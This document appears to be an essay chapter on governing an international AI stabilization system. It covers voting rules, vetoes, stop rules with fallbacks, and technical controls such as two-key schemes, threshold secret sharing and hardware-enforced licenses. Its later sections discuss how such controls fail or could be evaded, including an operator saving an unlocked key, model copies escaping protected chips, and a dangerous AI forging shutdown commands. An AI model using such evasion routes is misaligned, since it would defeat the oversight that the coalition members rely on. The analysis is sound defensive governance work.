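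Each party's estimate of how much good a project would do is off by some amount. If any party can act alone, the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic party favors it, and the more parties there are, the further above the truth that party's estimate tends to be. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

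In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but thought existing institutions usually contain the problem. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulfates into the stratosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the rest of the world's objections. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considered future AI an example of all three.

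### Five judges

Suppose five parties must each judge whether a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The 20 percent is only an illustration, because nobody knows how often a government or company would misjudge such a system. If the system is unsafe, the chance that at least one of the five thinks it safe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2 percent. The same arithmetic gives the results for stricter rules:

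| Who must approve a launch | Chance of launching an unsafe system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| One party named in advance | 20% | 20% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Any four | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, since whoever has the most pessimistic estimate decides. Majority voting does fairly well at avoiding both mistaken action and mistaken inaction, but the best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be.

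A yes vote is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe (0.8 against 0.2), and a no vote is four times as likely if it is unsafe. A 4–1 vote in favor is therefore 64 (4³) times as likely for a safe system. If half of all proposed systems are safe, launching after such a vote makes sense unless an unsafe launch would be more than 64 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks an unsafe system could kill everyone may well insist on unanimity. But blocking a safe system could also be fatal if another party's dangerous AI arrived first. The more likely that is, the harder it is to justify giving every party a veto.

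A president who decides alone is equivalent to the single named party. If each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a launch, the rule is close to requiring all five to agree. MacAskill's plan falls between these, because the United States alone or any four other founders could block a launch. If we ignore smaller members' votes and give each founder the same 20 percent chance of error, his coalition launches an unsafe system about 0.2 percent of the time and blocks a safe one 24.5 percent of the time. The American veto accounts for most of that blocking.

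A conscientious party could partly correct for the curse without any vote. Bostrom and colleagues advise it to consider only the case in which its decision matters. A party that can launch alone makes a difference only if all the others have decided against launching, so it should demand better evidence than it would if nobody else could act. A party with a veto makes a difference only if all the others approve. In the example, that means four equally good judges disagree with it, so it should usually give way unless it has evidence they lack. A government that objects because the system threatens its own interests has no reason to follow this advice.

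Fear of a catastrophe may also make parties less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a player that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to move first as the expected damage from a catastrophe grows. This effect depends on distrust and would occur even if every estimate were accurate, so it works differently from the unilateralist's curse, although the paper presents it as a form of that curse. The two effects would reinforce each other.

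*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, objects on historical grounds, quoting the original article's concession that deferring to the group might have done more harm than good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better, and that earlier societies already discouraged independent action too strongly. Ellsberg's case is also a better argument for letting one party raise an alarm than for letting one party launch a stabilization system. He gave the public a chance to judge a secret policy, whereas a party that launched alone would take a decision away from the public.

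### A mistake that everyone shares

Five parties that rely on the same proof will not make independent mistakes. If the world model leaves out some way for the system to cause harm, all five can check the certificate correctly and still be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes an unsafe system look safe to everyone. Even if all five must agree, the chance of launching an unsafe system is then

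0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0503

or about 5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent under majority rule. Doubling the number of vetoes to ten would lower the 5.03 percent only to 5.00. It would also raise the chance of blocking a safe system from 67 to 89 percent if the parties' errors about it were independent.

A unanimous vote to approve also becomes much weaker evidence of safety. If members' errors are independent, a safe system is 1,024 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a unanimous vote. With a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw, it is only about seven times as likely. A 4–1 vote is then more reassuring than a 5–0 vote, because a safe system is still 64 times as likely to get one. In this simple model, a shared flaw fools every member, so a single dissent rules one out. A real flaw might fool only some members, but a board that always votes unanimously should still ask whether its members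 are all relying on the same analysis.

Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Having a second team build its own world model would therefore help more than adding five vetoes. If each model independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be only 0.25 percent. The true figure would be higher because both teams would rely on much of the same science and data.

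The choice of voters can also create a shared bias. If only parties able to build the system may vote, the vote excludes any that never developed the ability because they decided early on that building it was a bad idea. The remaining voters are probably the most enthusiastic. Bostrom and colleagues also see a moral case for including everyone affected, which for a stabilization system means everyone, but they see some reason to exclude a party that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A company might do this if it sat on a coalition's board while preparing its own launch.

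### Five unequal members

Most coalitions would give some members more votes than others. Suppose that five members hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the votes. If a decision needs at least *q* percent, any group with more than 100 − *q* percent can block it, and a single member with a share that large has a veto.

| Votes needed | Members that can block alone | Smallest other groups that can block |
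|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | 40 with 25, 15 or 12; or 25, 15 and 12 together |
| At least two-thirds | 40 | 25 with 15 or 12; or 15, 12 and 8 together |
| At least 80% | 40 and 25 | 15 with 12 or 8 |

The members' voting shares are a poor measure of their power. At a simple majority, the members with 25, 15 and 12 percent have the same influence. The largest member needs any one of them to pass a decision, and all three must vote together to pass one without it. The member with 8 percent has no influence, because its votes never turn a losing combination into a majority. If costs followed votes, as they did in Intelsat, it would still pay 8 percent of them.

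Raising the threshold makes the smallest member useful to the others, but it also creates vetoes. Under a two-thirds rule, a member with 25 percent would have to increase its share to more than a third to get a veto. It might find it easier to ask for a threshold of 80 percent, especially if the other members paid more attention to shares than to thresholds. At that threshold, the members with 15 and 12 percent could also get a veto by privately agreeing to always vote together.

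### The same votes with a different default

A threshold only determines who can block a change. If the system has an expiry date, keeping it running is a change that needs votes. If it has none, stopping it is the change. The same five members and the same two-thirds rule can therefore produce opposite results:

| Members that want the system to continue | If renewal needs two-thirds | If stopping needs two-thirds |
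|---|---|---|
| 40, 25 and 15 (80%) | It continues | It continues |
| All except the largest (60%) | It ends | It continues |
| Only the largest (40%) | It ends | It continues |
| 12 and 8 (20%) | It ends | It ends |

The largest member can end the system alone if there is an expiry date, and can keep it running alone if there isn't. Under a two-thirds rule, the default, expiry or continuation, applies whenever support for continuing is between one-third and two-thirds. At an 80 percent threshold, it applies whenever support is between 20 and 80 percent, while at a simple majority it matters only in a tie. So when members negotiate the length of a mandate, they are also negotiating who will have a veto later. A state that expects to benefit most from the system would want no expiry date, and a wary partner would want short terms.

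Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, uses the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto" for the power to block the end of something. After the first Gulf War, the United States could use this power to keep UN sanctions on Iraq in place, because they had no end date. A sunset clause ends the reverse veto only when its date arrives. Under davidad's time bound of "some number of decades," members who changed their minds early would have to wait a long time for that date.

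The European Union recently changed its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets from a measure that expires by default to one that continues by default. EU governments imposed the freeze in 2022, and all 27 had to agree every six months to renew it (Kreilinger, 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Hungary, with about 2 percent of the EU's population, could have ended it by withholding its consent. On December 12, 2025, the EU put the freeze under an economic emergency power that needs only a qualified majority. The freeze now lasts until a qualified majority votes to end it, which normally takes 15 countries with 65 percent of the population. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the population between them could keep it in place.

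The European Commission, the EU's executive, must also propose ending the freeze before governments can vote to end it. If a stabilization system's treaty gave the operator the same power over ending the system, the operator could keep it running by not making a proposal.

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the change unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU exceeded its authority by using an economic power for foreign policy. Whatever the courts decide, Hungary's veto over each renewal did not let it block the decision to abolish renewals. Members of a stabilization coalition could lose their vetoes in the same way. To prevent this, any group able to block renewal would also need to be able to block changes to the renewal rule.

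### Making it hard to start and easy to stop

A coalition can set different thresholds for launching and stopping. The five unequal members might require 80 percent of the votes to launch but let any member or group with more than a third of them stop the system early. The two largest members would then both have to approve a launch. After the launch, the largest could stop the system alone, and the second largest could stop it with either the 15 percent member or the 12 percent member.

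This makes sense if a bad launch might be irreversible while an unnecessary stop could be corrected. It may also help members agree to launch. In Galbraith's account, a state unsure about a measure is more willing to accept it if the state can end it later. A strict rule for launching may therefore block fewer launches than its threshold suggests, provided members believe they can stop the system.

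An easy stop rule makes it more likely that a safe system will be stopped, and this risk accumulates over time. If any two of the five equal judges in the earlier example can stop the system at a yearly review, they fail to stop an unsafe system only 0.7 percent of the time, but they stop a safe one 26.3 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent from year to year, a safe system would have only about a 5 percent chance of surviving ten reviews, compared with about 55 percent if stopping it took three judges. A party that was satisfied last year would probably be satisfied again, so the system would last longer than these figures suggest. Even so, a coalition with an easy stop rule should expect to use it unnecessarily at some point.

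### Threatening to stop

A member that can stop the system can also demand concessions for leaving it on. The EU faces this problem because all 27 governments must agree every six months to renew its sanctions on about 2,600 people and organizations linked to Russia's war in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *EU extends sanctions against people over Russia’s war on Ukraine* reports that Hungary and Slovakia held up the renewal that extended the sanctions to September 15, 2026. They had earlier asked for several Russian oligarchs to be taken off the list. When the EU renewed the sanctions, it removed two living people.

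In September, Slovakia alone refused to extend the sanctions for a year. It wanted a six-month extension and several names removed, according to *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026). The day before the sanctions were due to lapse, the EU extended them for seven days to look for a solution, HNonline.sk's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026) reported. A six-month extension would have given Slovakia a second chance to bargain within a year.

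A member of a stabilization coalition could demand much more than a few names, such as an exemption in the specification for its own military laboratory. The other members could be tempted to agree if the alternative was no protection at all, but the concession would create the kind of danger the system was supposed to prevent.

The best reply to this objection is a safe fallback agreed in advance, such as an earlier version of the system with fewer powers. The threat then puts at risk only the difference in value between the system and the fallback. If the running system is worth 100 to the other members and the fallback 20, they might give up as much as 80 to keep it running. If the fallback is worth 90, they would give up at most 10. The member making the threat would also have to live with the fallback, so the others could reasonably refuse its demands if it would suffer more than they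 would.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a stop rule with a fallback. Security Council Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect, lifted earlier UN sanctions on Iran. Any of the seven countries in the agreement could restore them by reporting a serious violation, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single country could bring the sanctions back. As Galbraith notes, Iran could in theory use the rule too. But this gave Iran almost no bargaining power compared with its opponents, because it would only have restored the sanctions on itself, while they would not suffer from the fallback in the same way.

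Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognize them. So even a fallback everyone accepted in advance may lead to a dispute over whether it has taken effect.

If the fallback for a stabilization system were an older version, it might have the same flaw that led the members to stop the new one. The fallback could instead be an automatic halt to all large AI training, including the members' own. This would discourage threats to stop the system, because a member could not use the interruption to get ahead with its own AI. But members would need a way to detect and prevent such training without relying on the stopped system. They would also need to test the fallback, perhaps by running it for a week every year. Otherwise, the member that feared the fallback least would have the most bargaining power.

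A stop rule also has to specify who may use it, what they must show and how long they must wait. Galbraith thinks that letting a single state end a measure was worthwhile for the Iran agreement, but that most measures should require more than one state to end them. She also warns that a country that learns its permission to use force will expire in 60 days may use more force while it still can. An operator with 30 days left might likewise rush to build infrastructure that is hard to remove, so its powers should shrink as soon as members give notice.

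A compromise is to let a minority pause the system but not end it. In the example with five equal judges, any two could immediately switch to the fallback for 60 days. The system would then resume unless at least three voted to end it. If everyone judged the evidence afresh for the second vote, the chance of permanently stopping a safe system would fall from 26.3 to 1.5 percent. The chance of leaving an unsafe one running would rise from 0.7 to 6.4 percent, because a majority could mistakenly let it resume. The members would also need to limit how often the same two could order a pause, because otherwise those two could order a new one each time the system resumed and so hold a permanent veto.

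## Making a veto binding on whoever runs the machines

A coalition can vote to stop a stabilization system, but the vote has no effect if the operator leaves the machines running. To make the vote binding, a physical or technical barrier has to prevent the operator from running the system without the other members' consent. Britain and the United States built a simple barrier of this kind for the Thor, a nuclear missile that the Americans supplied and the Royal Air Force (RAF) kept in eastern England from 1958 to 1963.

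### Two keys for sixty missiles

Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes concerning the Supply of Intermediate Range Ballistic Missiles* (1958), Britain owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told the House of Commons that this meant a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958), so neither government could treat the other's silence as consent. Jones (2024), in *'A matter of joint decision'*, traces the origins of the Murphy-Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult each other.

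An American president could order the use of his own country's weapons on his own authority, but launching an armed Thor missile required both a British and an American officer. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that the British officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer received his orders through his own country's chain of command. The missile stayed on the ground if the British refused, and if only the Americans refused, the British could at most launch it with an unarmed warhead.

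The first plan was to store the warheads separately, which would have given the United States more control over them. But readying the missiles with warheads from the base at Lakenheath would have taken 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the allies chose to leave the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. The American secretary of state had been warned that his country's "only real control" would then be one of the firing keys.

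Even the two-key control had a flaw. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers began correcting the fault in all the missiles, but another launch officer recalled that thinking up ways around the two keys was "a game we all played," apparently to find weaknesses.

The two vetoes were formally equal, but not at the launch site. Only one American took part in each launch, alongside a British crew, and the missiles never had the electronic code locks that the United States later put on other weapons. Twigge and Scott think that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles without permission in a crisis, but that the Americans could hardly have launched one against British wishes. An AI company's engineers would have a similar advantage over a single foreign inspector in their control room.

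The keys also controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of the RAF's Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. Scott, in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that 24 British bombers were carrying American bombs, which broke American custody rules. The operator of a stabilization system could likewise copy the model onto more computers or prepare a new specification long before reaching the step that needed its partners' consent.

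A stabilization system would run for years, so its partners would need keys that the operator had to request repeatedly. A missile requires consent only once, before launch, because it can't be recalled.

### Any three of five holders

If a system requires two keys, losing either holder blocks everything. In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to divide a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it but fewer cannot. In this method, called threshold secret sharing, the secret is usually the key to something encrypted, such as a trained model.

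Shamir's method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7. The person dividing it picks two other numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and find its value at zero. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot, because a parabola through their two points could have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

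The choice of *k* involves a trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five holders is reachable in time with probability 0.9, and that an attacker coerces each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

| Holders needed | Enough holders answer in time | Attacker can unlock the system | Attacker can keep it locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 0.05% |
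| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% | 41.0% |

A three-of-five rule looks best here, since the members can almost always unlock the system, and an attacker can rarely unlock it or keep it locked. Requiring all five makes theft nearly impossible, but the members could then unlock the system only 59 percent of the time, and an attacker who coerced any one of them could keep it locked.

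It is optimistic to assume that the holders are independent. If all five kept their shares on the same brand of device, and there were a 2 percent chance that an attacker had broken it, the risk of an unauthorized unlocking would rise from 0.9 to 2.8 percent under the three-of-five rule and from almost zero to 2 percent under the five-of-five rule. Three holders who depend on the same ally for their defense are not very independent either.

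Secret sharing has a more basic weakness as a control on an operator. Once three holders have combined their shares, the computer that receives the key can store it, and the operator no longer needs the holders' approval. MacAskill's encrypted and divided model would have the same weakness unless something prevented the operator from saving the unlocked copy. A related technique never assembles the key. Each holder uses its own share to produce part of a digital signature, and three parts combine into a valid one. The holders could use this to sign a license that lets the system run until a certain date, after which the operator would need them to sign another.

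Holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, which would help when a government leaves the coalition or a share may have leaked. But the old shares still work together, so enough of the old holders must actually destroy theirs.

### Chips that check for permission

A license is binding only if the machine cannot run without it. If software checks for the license, an operator with ordinary chips could remove the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into the hardware. ARIA commissioned the work, Dalrymple had the original idea, and he and Ammann are co-authors.

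Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the results, sign statements about what the AI chip had done, or block a forbidden computation. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase all secrets inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

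Several governments could set the rules together. They might require joint approval for any large training run, or allow a model to run only on particular chips with particular safeguards. For a stabilization system, they could require that the chips run only the controller with the approved certificate.

Rules need updating, but an operator that disliked a new rule would have good reason not to install it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes that each update expire after a period such as three months. A chip without a current update would stop working or allow only a limited set of uses. All the approving states would have to sign a new update, but a majority could extend the old one.

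With five approvers, one can veto any change to the rules but cannot shut the system down by refusing to sign. Three could shut it down by letting the current update expire, and the operator could not overrule them. Requiring unanimity lets the state least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules are, a drawback that Aarne and Petrie accept. They suggest that smaller states might share one approver's seat.

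The same hardware could instead give each of the five states a veto over stopping the chips. If a license from any one state were enough to keep the chips running, all five would have to withhold consent to stop them. The members must therefore agree on which veto they want before anyone manufactures the chips.

### Trusting the lock

Such a lock is useful only if rivals believe nobody has built in a secret way to open it. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that experts from each side examine line by line. If that isn't enough, two blocs could each make a guarantee processor and put both in every device, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. They could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

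Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices, taking some of them apart. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. If only one device were sabotaged, their chance of catching it would be 0.1 percent. This gap is serious because training a forbidden model takes many chips, but one compromised device may be enough to steal a trained model.

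Much of this does not exist yet, although in 2025 companies already sold chips that could encrypt data during use and prove some facts about their own configuration, and open designs for security processors were available. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their proposal was feasible, but expected very strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding protections to existing chips.

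Dalrymple originally hoped that the chips would enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, and that the rules would restrict later rules. Petrie and colleagues thought this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because nobody can yet define a prohibited backdoor precisely enough for a chip to detect one. So the hardware could enforce the current agreement against the operator, but it could not protect outsiders if all the approvers later agreed on something abusive.

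Aarne and Petrie also doubt that automatic enforcement is always better than letting states verify each other's compliance. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and removing those restrictions might take a long time. With verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie see an exception if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not find very plausible in 2025. A stabilization system might fit that exception, because whoever took control of it could start using it at once.

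### Copies, seizures and delays

No arrangement of keys can control a copy of the model that has left the protected chips. A thief could run that copy on older or unregistered hardware, though perhaps slowly at first. The lock therefore has to work from the first day of training. If it were added just before launch, the members would have no control over any earlier copy or the engineers' backups.

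The state that hosts the machines has a different advantage, because it can send soldiers into the building, arrest the technicians or cut the electricity. If the enclosures worked, the host would find the chips erased and could not use the system, and the other members could refuse to license any missing chips. But the system would still have stopped, so the host would have a veto over its operation that no treaty had granted. Under a three-of-five rule, the host could also try to coerce two other holders and add their shares to its own.

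The members also need time to respond. If they conferred for an hour about a faulty grid controller that acts every five minutes, it would make 12 more decisions in that time. A system that acted through the world's computers could do far more in an hour, and stopping it would not undo the damage. Automatic monitors would have to handle the first few minutes.

Shorter licenses limit the damage but demand more of the holders. With the three-of-five rule and the probabilities used earlier, a license would lapse by accident about once in 29 years if the holders renewed it every three months, about once in two years if weekly, and about 75 times a year if hourly. Holders could make accidental lapses rarer by signing early. They could also let computers sign for them, but a key on a computer that signs every hour is easier to steal than one in a safe, and the computer might keep signing while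 the holders were still trying to find out what had gone wrong.

### Spreading the machines and the switches

MacAskill would split the computers between the United States and its partners. The effect depends on how the members divide the work. If every site holds the whole model, the others can take over when one fails, but a host or thief has more chances to take the model, as with Bengio's network of laboratories. The members would also have to pay for spare machines. With five equal sites, they would need 25 percent more computing power to cover the loss of one and 67 percent more to cover the loss of two.

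They could instead divide the model so that no site could run it alone. A host that seized its own site would get only part of the model, but it could stop the whole system by disconnecting that site. Distance would also slow the system. A signal in an optical fiber takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from London to Tokyo and back, so a model that needed one such exchange per word could write no more than about ten words a second on any one task. That may be acceptable for planning a power grid, but probably not for stopping a fast cyberattack.

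Keeping whole copies of the system inside sealed chips, with a joint license for all the sites, would avoid both the delay and the easy theft. This is probably the best arrangement if the hardware can resist a government that has months to attack it, but nobody has shown that it can.

The off-switches in MacAskill's plan involve a similar choice. One option is to send a shutdown command. This is fast, but an attacker who forged the command could turn off the world's defenses, and a dangerous AI would have a strong reason to try. Petrie and colleagues would make it impossible to trigger their chips' self-erasure remotely, presumably for a similar reason. The other option is to withhold the next license. This is slower and leaves no command to forge, but an attacker could produce the same effect by cutting the holders' communications for long enough.

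A switch that destroys chips is also much more damaging to use by mistake than one that pauses them. Replacing a destroyed data center could take months, during which the world might have no protection. Leaders would know this and might hesitate even when they had good reason to act.

Foreign staff at each site could help with several of these problems, especially if there were enough of them to avoid the position of the lone American at a Thor launch. They could see what the operator was doing, keep some of the keys and disconnect machines by hand if communications failed. The host government could still expel them, but the other members would then know to withhold the next license.
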